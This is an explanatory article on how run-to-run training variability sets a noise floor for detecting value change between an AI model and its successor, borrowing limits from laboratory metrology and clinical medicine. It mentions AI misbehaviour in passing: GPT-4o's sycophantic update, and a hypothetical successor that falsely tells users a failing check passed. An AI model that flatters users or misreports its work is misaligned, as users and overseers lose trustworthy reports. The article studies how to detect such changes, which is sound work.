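# Run-to-run variability of training as a noise floor for detecting value change in AI models

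## Training runs, seeds and the comparison of an AI model with its successor

Run-to-run variability is the difference between AI models that a developer produces by repeating the same training procedure. The data, settings and code stay the same, but training relies heavily on random numbers, so the resulting models are not identical. Two of them can score alike on standard tests and still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

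Run-to-run variability complicates a comparison that AI developers regularly have to make, between a new model (the successor) and the one it replaces (the predecessor). Suppose the successor refuses more requests or flatters its users more. The difference may come from something the developer changed in training, or it may be chance, so that training again with nothing changed would have given a different result. Telling these apart requires some idea of the noise floor, which is the size of difference that two models from the same procedure rarely exceed under the same measurement.

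Comparing an AI model with its successor matters more now that AI systems do a growing part of the work of building the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the newest developer figure, which is self-reported. Agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the company cautioned that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Anthropic has instead given a share of the work, stating that its own model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

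### Pretraining and post-training

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training means adjusting them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. At each step the training program takes a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

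$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\nabla L$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Real training programs use more elaborate versions of this rule, but in all of them each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Run-to-run variability depends on this feature.

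Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline requests. Those habits come mostly from post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training program makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The relative weights of the reward signals (correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer) shape the final model's behaviour.

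A model's successor may start from a new base model, or it may be the old base model with new post-training. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, often combining many minor adjustments that the company had tested separately.

### Recipes, runs and checkpoints

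People tend to use "the model" for three different things. The recipe is everything the developer fixes about training: data, architecture, objectives, settings and the order of the stages. A training run is one complete execution of that recipe and yields one model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during a run.

Checkpoints from one run differ because training continued between them, but even completed runs of the same recipe can differ. If a developer finds that the last few checkpoints of a run are much alike, this shows that the run had stabilized, but not whether another run would have produced a similar model. The choice of which checkpoint to release can also add a little variation, unless the developer fixed the selection rule in advance, which makes it part of the recipe.

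A successor's training recipe can include its predecessor's outputs. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how the behaviour of present models may carry over into later ones, points out that developers probably train almost all current language models partly on synthetic data, including answers and reasoning traces from earlier models. Developers choose those traces because they led to correct solutions, but the essay cites experiments that suggest they can transmit more than skill. In these experiments, a student model picked up a teacher's intentions even after the experimenters had removed every case where the teacher acted on them. Forethought finds it hard to say how strong the effect is in practice, and expects developers to override narrow, easily noticed behaviours without much trouble by training against them. If the effect is real, a quirk that the predecessor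 acquired by chance becomes a systematic influence on the successor once the predecessor's answers enter its training data.

### What varies when the recipe does not

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from a single number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a researcher who wants a second run of a training recipe changes only the seed.

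In pretraining, the seed sets the initial weights, which have to be random because units that started out identical would receive identical adjustments and never develop different functions. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so two post-training runs on one base model begin at the same point. In both stages, the seed also sets the order of the data, which determines which texts end up together in batch $B_t$ and which ones the network is trained on early or late. In recipes that use dropout, the seed also determines which units the program switches off at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any few of them. Many developers of large language models leave dropout out of pretraining.

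Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of variability because the model learns from answers it samples at random from its own probabilities. Suppose that early in one run the model happens to produce a short, firm refusal to a borderline request, and the refusal receives a high reward. The update makes such refusals slightly more likely, so more of them appear in later samples and receive rewards in turn. In another run, the model may not produce such a refusal when it would have made a difference. Shuffling the training data creates no such feedback loop, because the texts are the same in any order.

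Rounding can also differ between runs, and the seed does not control it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 after rounding, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. A training run spreads its sums over thousands of processors, and the order in which the partial results arrive can vary from one execution to the next. Identical seeds therefore do not guarantee identical models. A developer can force a fixed order of operations, but this usually slows training.

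Most of these differences are tiny when they arise, but they can grow with each training step. Slightly different weights give a slightly different gradient, which makes the weights differ a little more. How far apart the finished models end up varies with the behaviour in question, and researchers can measure it only by repeating the training run.

According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer who posts on X as "Roon" says that a model's personality can shift with every training run even if the dataset does not change. Roon attributes this to random elements of training such as reinforcement learning, and adds that it is nearly impossible to recreate the same personality even within a single run. This is an insider's observation, given without the number of runs, a test or the size of the shift. Even with the same dataset, somebody may have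 changed the reward signals or the settings between runs. The observation is still useful because outsiders seldom get to compare two full runs of a commercial recipe.

Many differences between a model and its successor come from the training recipe, including some that look accidental. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that mentioned goblins unusually often. The habit was stronger in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI employees noticed it as soon as they began testing the newer model. The company traced it to a reward signal that favoured such language and removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Someone who saw only the two models' outputs could easily have mistaken the habit for a chance result of one training run.

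### Values as dispositions

The concern in these comparisons is a change in values, such as the successor giving less weight to honesty or more to pleasing people, rather than harmless quirks such as a fondness for goblins. There is no agreed method for determining a model's values from its weights. One can ask the model what it values, but training also shapes its answer, which may not match how it handles real requests.

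So researchers study dispositions instead. A disposition is what a model tends to do in a class of situations, much as glass is fragile while it sits safely on the shelf. Because a language model usually draws its answers at random, it may refuse a request on one try and help on the next, and the sensible measure is a rate:

$$d(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,P_\theta(\text{behaviour} \mid x)\,\right]$$

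The quantity $d$ is the probability that the answer of the model with weights $\theta$ to a prompt $x$, drawn at random from a collection $D$, shows the behaviour. A tester estimates $d$ by collecting answers and counting how many show it.

A model's values can be measured through its dispositions, such as how often it refuses a type of request, but a refusal rate combines refusals with different causes. A refusal can come from something like concern about harm, from misreading an innocent question, or from a habit of brushing off certain topics. A shift in one disposition is therefore weak evidence that a value has changed, and shifts in several dispositions that the same value would explain are better evidence.

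The rate also depends on the collection $D$. A test is in-distribution when its prompts resemble the data the developer trained the model on, and out-of-distribution when they do not. Suppose a model learned to decline dangerous requests in short English conversations. New requests of that sort are an in-distribution test. The same requests halfway through a long programming task, or in a language that post-training barely covered, are an out-of-distribution test. The distinction is blurry for language models, since pretraining data contains a bit of nearly everything, and people often use the terms relative to post-training only. Training pushes every run of a recipe towards the same answers on the training data and similar prompts. This pressure is weaker or absent on other prompts, so one would expect runs to differ more there.

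A developer can also miss a change because it has no test for it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Pre-launch test results had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI describes no second run with the same changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy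 would have recurred.

### A running example

In a simpler, invented case, a developer has one model in service and a successor ready for release. A tester gives both models the same 1,000 borderline prompts, such as questions about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, collects one answer to each prompt from each model, and counts refusals the same way for both. The predecessor refuses 120 times (12%) and the successor 150 times (15%). The successor was trained with newer data and somewhat different reward weights, but nobody at the company meant to change how often the model refuses.

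Refusals are a good example because they are easy to count and people notice them. Forethought observes that many users would see broader refusals as overreach, while narrower ones would look irresponsible. Companies that build software on a model also rely on its refusals, and may have to add their own safeguards if the refusals disappear.

The three-point difference could have any of three explanations. The models may not differ in their dispositions at all, and the successor just happened to refuse more often in this set of answers. The successor may really refuse more, but only because of how this run went, and another run of the same recipe would have landed at 12% or 11%. Or the new data and reward weights may raise the refusal rate on average across repeated runs. The tester can easily check the first explanation by collecting more answers. The other two are harder to tell apart because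 the developer has only one model from each recipe, and questioning those two models further will not show what a second run would have produced.

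## What a noise floor is and what it separates

The refusal rate that a tester records for a model is the sum of three parts:

$$y = \mu + b + e$$

The recipe average $\mu$ is the average rate across models from very many training runs of the same recipe. The run effect $b$ is the difference between this model's true rate and $\mu$. The measurement noise $e$ is the difference between the recorded score and that true rate, $\mu + b$. Testing the same model again gives a new $e$ but the same $b$, and only another training run gives a new $b$.

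Subtracting the predecessor (P) from the successor (S) gives the three explanations of a difference:

$$y_S - y_P = \underbrace{(\mu_S - \mu_P)}_{\text{recipe effect}} + \underbrace{(b_S - b_P)}_{\text{run effects}} + \underbrace{(e_S - e_P)}_{\text{measurement noise}}$$

In the running example, the recipe, the training run and the measurement could all contribute to the difference in refusal rates. Suppose the predecessor's recipe averages 12.5% refusals, its one run came out 0.3 points low, and the test read another 0.2 points low, giving the recorded 12%. Suppose also that the successor's recipe averages 12.9%, its run came out 1.6 points high, and the test read another 0.5 points high, giving 15%. The tester would see only the three-point difference, not that 0.4 points of it come from the recipes, 1.9 from the runs and 0.7 from the measurement.

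### Value change and value drift

The value change is the real difference between the two models' dispositions, and it combines the recipe effect and the run effects. Users will encounter all of it. Value drift is the recipe effect alone, the part that would recur on average if the developer trained both models again. In the invented example, the value change is 2.3 points and the value drift is 0.4 points.

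Whether a difference counts as drift or noise depends on which training stages one holds fixed. Suppose a predecessor picks up a quirk by chance and passes it to its successor through its answers. The quirk will return each time the developer repeats the successor's training, so it counts as drift. But it usually would not appear if the developer repeated the predecessor's training as well. Two models built on the same base model also share the chance effects of its pretraining, which mostly cancel when one subtracts their scores. A "second run" therefore has to repeat exactly the stages that the succession repeated.

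The sum is also a simplification. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained to act in small grid worlds, uses a longer version with one term for maps that are hard for every agent and another for maps that suit one training seed better than others. A sum for language models probably needs something like the second term. One run might refuse more chemistry questions than other runs but fewer medical ones, leaving its overall refusal rate average. A tester who suspects this has to compare the models topic by topic.

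### The definition

Take two independent runs of one recipe and measure both models in the same way, with scores $y$ and $y'$. The noise floor $F$ is the value that the difference between them stays within 95% of the time:

$$P\left(|y - y'| \le F\right) = 0.95$$

The recipe average is the same in both scores and cancels, so only run effects and measurement noise remain. The 95% is a convention, and a developer who wants fewer false alarms can choose a higher figure. If both kinds of variation roughly follow a bell curve, with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ for run effects and $\sigma_e$ for measurement noise, the floor is

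$$F = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

In the refusal example, whether the three-point difference exceeds the noise floor depends on the size of the run effects. If $\sigma_e$ were one point and there were no run effects, the floor would be 2.8 points and the difference would just exceed it. If $\sigma_b$ were also one point, the floor would be 3.9 points and the difference would fall below it.

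Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in benchmark accuracy between versions of their training data. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been explaining, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

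They treat the 7.7-point range as their noise floor, which differs slightly from the definition above. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, the bell-curve formula would put $F$ higher, at about 12 points, because the range of three runs tends to be smaller than the difference that two runs seldom exceed. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which would put the floor anywhere between 6 and 77. The scores also don't look much like a bell curve, with two runs close together and one far below. This is a reason to define the floor by how often differences between runs exceed it, and to treat the formula as an approximation that may fail.

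### What the floor is not

The error bar on a published evaluation is usually a standard error, which describes how much the score would typically vary if the tester repeated the evaluation on the same model. It does not include variation between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) separates these two sources of variation by distinguishing evaluation seeds, which determine the answers sampled from one fixed checkpoint, from training seeds, each of which gives a different checkpoint. A small standard error over evaluation seeds shows that the score would reproduce on that checkpoint, but does not show what a model from another training run would score.

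Even a thorough account of evaluation noise can leave out run effects. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides total noise into the randomness in a model's answers to each question and the randomness in which questions the test includes. Both belong to $e$, so their total is appropriate for comparing two existing models but too small for comparing training recipes.

The word "floor" can refer to variation from resampling one model's answers or from retraining the model. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tracks silence-loss, meaning abstentions that a reference model makes and a candidate model loses. Its floor is the reference model's silence-loss against itself when its answers are sampled again. The paper also compares models trained independently with the same recipe. For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, silence-loss between these models ranged from 1.7% to 22.9%,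 which covers every value the paper reports for a trained model against its reference. A result can therefore be clearly above a resampling floor and still be no larger than the difference that changing the training seed produces.

To find the size of the run effects alone, one has to remove the measurement noise from the variation between runs. Variances of independent parts add up, so the calculation is a subtraction:

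$$\sigma_b^2 = \sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 - \sigma_e^2$$

*GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, uses a subtraction of this kind. It repeated training eight times with the seeds fixed and subtracted the residual variation from the variation observed when the seeds changed.

The noise floor is also different from the smallest difference that matters in practice, which the developer has to judge by thinking about consequences. A half-point rise in how often a model helps someone make a poison could matter a great deal even if it is far below the floor. Almost nobody might care about a ten-point rise in mentions of goblins, even if it is far above the floor. More runs would give a better estimate of the floor, but they would not help the developer decide which differences matter.

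### Repeatability limits and reference change values

Other fields worked out the same arithmetic long ago. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), which reproduces the first part of the international standard ISO 5725, treats every laboratory result as $y = m + B + e$. Here $m$ is the general mean for the material, $B$ is the part of the result peculiar to one laboratory, and $e$ is the random error of a single measurement. The sixth part of the standard, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), turns this into two limits:

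$$r = 2.8\,\sigma_r \qquad\qquad R = 2.8\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

The repeatability limit $r$ applies to two results obtained in one laboratory by the same operator, on the same equipment, within a short time. The reproducibility limit $R$ applies to two results from different laboratories, so it also includes the variation between laboratories, $\sigma_L$. As before, the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one result, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the factor is $1.96\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.77. ISO rounds this up to 2.8 to give non-statisticians a simple rule of thumb, and advises them to treat a difference above the limit as "suspect" and investigate it.

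For AI models, the repeatability limit $r$ corresponds to testing one model twice, and the reproducibility limit $R$ corresponds to testing models from two runs of the same recipe. The noise floor therefore corresponds to $R$. A developer who used $r$ instead would raise false alarms whenever run effects were large.

If each laboratory averages $n$ results, ISO's limit becomes $2.8\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2/n}$. Averaging shrinks the random error, but the limit never falls below $2.8\,\sigma_L$. Similarly, collecting a million answers from each model would lower the noise floor to about $2.8\,\sigma_b$, but not below it.

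The comparison with laboratories breaks down in one respect. Laboratories measure the same material, so a difference between them is an error in somebody's result. Two runs of a recipe are different models, and a difference between their dispositions is real. Clinical chemistry has a closer parallel, because a patient's blood really does change from day to day. *Variation in Laboratory Reports* describes a set point for each substance in each person's body, random fluctuation around it (within-subject biological variation), and analytical variation that comes from the test itself. When a doctor compares two results from one patient, the threshold is the reference change value:

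$$\text{RCV} = \sqrt{2} \times Z \times \sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_I^2}$$

*Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, defines $CV_A$ as the analytical variation and $CV_I$ as the within-subject variation, both as percentages of the average level. $Z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%.

| Comparing AI models | Comparing laboratories | Comparing one patient's blood tests |
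|---|---|---|
| Recipe average | General mean | Set point |
| Run effect | Laboratory component | Within-subject biological variation |
| Measurement noise | Random error | Analytical variation |
| Noise floor | Reproducibility limit | Reference change value |

*Moving percentage of failed delta checks* applies the formula to creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to monitor the kidneys. With an analytical variation of 2.5%, a within-subject variation of 4.7% and 99% confidence, the threshold is 19%. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* uses variations of 4.59% and 5.95% for creatinine, which give a threshold of 27% at the same confidence. A 22% rise in creatinine would therefore exceed the first threshold but not the second, even though both papers use the same formula.

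Differences between substances are far larger. In the same set of values, the 95% threshold is 3.35% for sodium, which the body regulates tightly, and 103% for direct bilirubin, a breakdown product of old red blood cells. Blood has no single reference change value, and I expect that a training recipe has no single noise floor either. A developer needs separate floors for refusals, flattery and deception.

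The formula for the reference change value contains only variation and nothing about disease. A change above the threshold is probably not chance, but the doctor still has to decide whether it calls for treatment. Clinical writers sometimes blur this distinction between chance and importance. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, for example, recommends the reference change value for judging whether a change is likely to be clinically relevant.

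### Twin successors

A model's run effect lasts as long as the model is in service, unlike a patient's fluctuation, which passes and will be different in next week's sample.

A developer uses the same training recipe twice to train a successor model and gets two models, Anna and Ben. They score alike on all the usual tests. Then a tester gives them a long programming task with an approaching deadline and a check that keeps failing. In 8% of such cases, Anna falsely tells the user that the check passed. Ben and the predecessor never do. The tester has repeated this often enough that measurement noise is negligible.

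If the developer wants to know what the recipe does, perhaps to decide whether to keep the new reward weights, the gap between Anna and Ben is noise. The recipe would look worse than it is to someone who had seen only Anna, and better to someone who had seen only Ben. The developer should average over runs, though two runs give only a rough average.

If Anna is already in service and the developer wants to know what she will do next month, her 8% is the signal. Every user who brings her a failing check faces that rate, even though Ben would have been honest. Anna shows a value change of eight points relative to the predecessor, whether or not there is any value drift.

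The ISO standard draws the same distinction for laboratories. If the same two laboratories always compare results with each other, they should determine the fixed bias between them. The standard treats the bias as a draw from a distribution only for general statements about unspecified laboratories. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of how models develop during training, points out that AI researchers often make this choice without noticing when they study a phenomenon across seeds and so treat seed-specific details as noise.

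If many runs of the old recipe never produced a deceptive model and half the runs of the new one do, the new recipe created the risk of deception, and luck explains only why Anna deceives and Ben doesn't. The average deception rate has risen from 0% to about 4%, which is value drift by the definition above. That average matches neither twin's rate, so a developer should also look at the spread of the runs.

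The developer could ship Ben. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats the seed as another setting that developers may search over to find a good model, and warns against comparing methods by score distributions that vary only the seed. If a developer always trains two models and ships the more honest one, that selection is part of the recipe, so the noise floor has to compare the models selected in two separate runs of the whole recipe. Selecting this way only helps if the developer has a test that reveals the deception before release.

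### What the null hypothesis means when recipes always differ

A statistical test usually starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect, and measures how unlikely the data would be if that were true. For recipe effects, this claim is implausible because the successor has newer data and different reward weights, so its average refusal rate is unlikely to match the predecessor's exactly. With enough runs, a test would reject exact equality nearly every time, and the developer would learn nothing from it.

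The noise floor avoids this problem by using the null hypothesis as a standard of comparison, so nobody has to believe that the two recipes are equal. The developer checks whether the successor differs from the predecessor by more than another run of the same recipe plausibly would. If it does, a recipe effect is a better explanation than chance alone. If it doesn't, the recipes may still differ, because a modest recipe effect can be too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation.

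To test the recipe effect directly, a developer needs several runs of each recipe and a null hypothesis that could be true. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, so that researchers could draw conclusions about the training procedure and not just one resulting model. To compare two procedures, they recommend testing the average difference against a threshold fixed in advance, usually zero. The null hypothesis might then be "the new procedure is no better than the old". For values, the corresponding null hypothesis would be that the successor's recipe produces no more deception than the predecessor's, which could be true even though the recipes differ. A developer could also set the threshold at the smallest difference that matters, which would make the judgement of importance explicit.

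For the question about the deployed model, the null hypothesis is that these two models have the same disposition. Testing it requires accounting only for measurement noise, so no retraining is necessary, and Anna fails the test immediately.

There remains the choice of whose runs set the floor. The formula above assumes that run effects vary equally in both recipes. The reference change value depends on a similar assumption, that all individuals share one within-subject variation, as *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* notes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos make the same caveat about applying their three-seed result to other model families. If the recipes vary by different amounts, the yardstick for comparing one run of each becomes

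$$1.96\sqrt{\sigma_{b,P}^2 + \sigma_{b,S}^2 + 2\sigma_e^2}$$

A developer who has repeated only the predecessor's recipe knows $\sigma_{b,P}$ but has to guess $\sigma_{b,S}$. If the successor's recipe adds a long stage of reinforcement learning that makes its runs vary more, the predecessor's noise floor will be too low.

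## Noise in the measurement: sampled answers, prompt wording and graders

Measurement noise is the part of the noise floor that a tester can study without training another model. It has several sources, and a larger test reduces only some of them. Random variation between sampled answers averages out as the number of answers grows. A badly worded instruction or a lenient grading model shifts the results in the same direction every time, so collecting more answers doesn't reduce the error.

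### Sampled answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a program draws each token of an answer. At temperature 1 the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each (five seeds at each of four temperatures). A grading model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, but with the temperature fixed at 1, the labels of the five answers still differed for 19.4% of requests on average.

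The disagreement occurs mostly on requests where the right answer is unclear. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. In one model, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test of borderline prompts, like the one in the running example, should therefore have more sampling noise than a test of blatant ones.

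Flips like these make single prompts poor evidence. If the predecessor refused a question and the successor answered it, asking both again may well reverse the result. The overall rate is much steadier, because chance refusals and chance answers mostly offset each other over hundreds of prompts. To measure this steadiness, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each of 40 model versions the same 180 questions twice. The questions tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needs. The two rates for the same unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points. The difference in the running example is the same size, though that test has over five times as many prompts.

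### The choice and wording of prompts

The thousand prompts in a test are a sample of all the prompts a tester could have written. A different thousand would give a somewhat different refusal rate for the same model, and so would rewording the original thousand.

Published estimates of the effect of prompt wording vary widely. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites an experiment in which accuracy varied by 76 points with formatting alone. Yet in Messing's own analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording explained only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses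 as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained by wording to 70%. At least some of the very large wording effects probably arise because the scoring program fails to find an answer, and have little to do with the model's disposition.

Wording is a more serious problem for questions about values, which have no answer key. Researchers often use social science surveys to find out which culture's values a language model matches. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this practice: that the measured alignment is a property of the model and not of the evaluation's design, that alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They concluded that the survey-based approach has significant limitations and needs systematic robustness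 checks. If the first assumption fails, a tester who changes the survey's layout between predecessor and successor could report a change in values that came only from the new layout.

The model's settings also affect the result. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a version trained only on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the first model's rate of aligned answers on the self-interest questions was about 1 point lower, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points lower. Keeping the settings constant makes a comparison fair, but a tester who uses only one setting can miss a large change.

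### The grading model

Testers rarely read thousands of answers themselves, so they usually have another language model identify the refusals. Larsen had two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers. They agreed on 89.1%, but most of the answers were plain refusals, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. By Larsen's counts, the refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama as the grader and 80.4% with Claude. A developer who switched graders between predecessor and successor could therefore measure a difference of more than six points between two identical models.

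Human graders don't agree perfectly either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors independently labeled 1,200 answers, and their kappa on refusal was 0.65. Some answers explain at length why a request is dangerous and then help a little, and it isn't obvious whether they count as refusals.

The effect of grader error depends on the comparison. Messing analysed answers from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three graders. Differences in how strict the graders were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Kaplan, by contrast, found that the grader caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. When it graded 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5%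 of the time.

These results are compatible because Messing's analysis covers how much the score would change with a different grader, while Kaplan used one grader throughout and measured only its inconsistency. Kaplan's figure is more relevant for comparing a model with its successor, since a grader that is equally strict with both models adds the same error to both scores, and the error cancels in the difference.

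The weak point in that argument is its assumption of equal strictness. Larsen's graders disagreed most often over answers that Llama called refusals and Claude called partial compliance. If a successor refuses as often as its predecessor but explains its refusals more, the stricter grader would report a fall in refusals and the other would report no change. Kaplan allows for a milder version of this problem, a change that the grader misses entirely. Repeating the test with the same grader will not reveal either problem, but a second grader from another model family might, and so might human labels for a sample of answers from both the predecessor and the successor. Messing estimates that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost.

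### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully remove sampling noise. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Averaged over the four models, the label still changed for 7.8% of requests, although some of those changes came from the grader's inconsistency.

The cause is the same rounding that makes training runs diverge. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explain the effect. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the program adds numbers. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a user cannot control which other requests arrive at the same time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that the resulting differences,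 in the last digit of a probability, can change the output when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. The rest of the answer may then be completely different. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts in the probabilities and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise, too, should therefore be greatest where the model does not strongly favor one option.

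Messing cites research in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine points, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites shifts of up to 16.6 points from changing only the software that runs the model. These are the largest reported effects, but in Kaplan's study the rate of one unmodified model varied by at most about 3 points between server instances.

Some software gives the same result in every batch, but it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. A less demanding precaution is to run the predecessor and successor at the same time, on the same servers and software, so that server conditions affect both.

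Even perfectly repeatable answers at temperature 0 would be of little use if users talk to the model at temperature 1. A model that begins its answer with a refusal 60% of the time at temperature 1 would do so every time at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example of true-or-false questions where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one. Lowering the temperature to 0 raises the average score from 67% to 75% without changing the model. Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and collecting more answers.

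### Asking both models the same prompts

For a refusal rate $p$ from $n$ unrelated prompts with one answer each, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the running example, the standard error is 1.03 points for the predecessor (12% of 1,000) and 1.13 points for the successor (15%). If the tester had given each model its own set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.03^2 + 1.13^2} = 1.53$ points, and the 95% interval around the three-point difference would run from almost exactly zero to six.

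But both models had the same prompts, and some prompts are more likely to draw a refusal from any model. If the test happens to contain many of those, both rates go up and the difference stays about the same. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the difference on each prompt:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_S) + \mathrm{Var}(s_P) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_S, s_P)}{n}}$$

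Here $s_S$ and $s_P$ are 1 if the model refused the prompt and 0 if it didn't. The more the two models agree on which prompts to refuse, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. Suppose both models refused 75 of the prompts, only the successor refused another 75, and only the predecessor refused another 45. Then the variance of the difference is $0.120 - 0.03^2 = 0.119$, and the standard error falls from 1.53 to 1.09 points without any extra answers. The interval now runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points, so the two models very probably do have different refusal rates on prompts of this kind.

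All of this assumes unrelated prompts. If the thousand prompts are really 200 requests in five wordings each, a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others, and the test contains less information than its size suggests. The clustered standard error corrects for this by adding up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

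where $d_i$ is the difference between the models on prompt $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference. When prompts in a group are unrelated, the cross terms roughly cancel and the result is the ordinary paired error. When they move together, the result is larger. If the differences correlated at 0.15 within each request, the standard error in the example would rise from 1.09 to about 1.4 points. In real data the correction can be much bigger. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one.

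Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster, and counting them as separate prompts would be the same mistake. They do help, though. With $K$ answers per prompt from each model, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_P^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, and $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are the average variances of repeated answers to one prompt. Only the second part shrinks with $K$. If the answers account for 0.100 of the 0.119 in the example, then ten answers per prompt bring the standard error down to 0.54 points.

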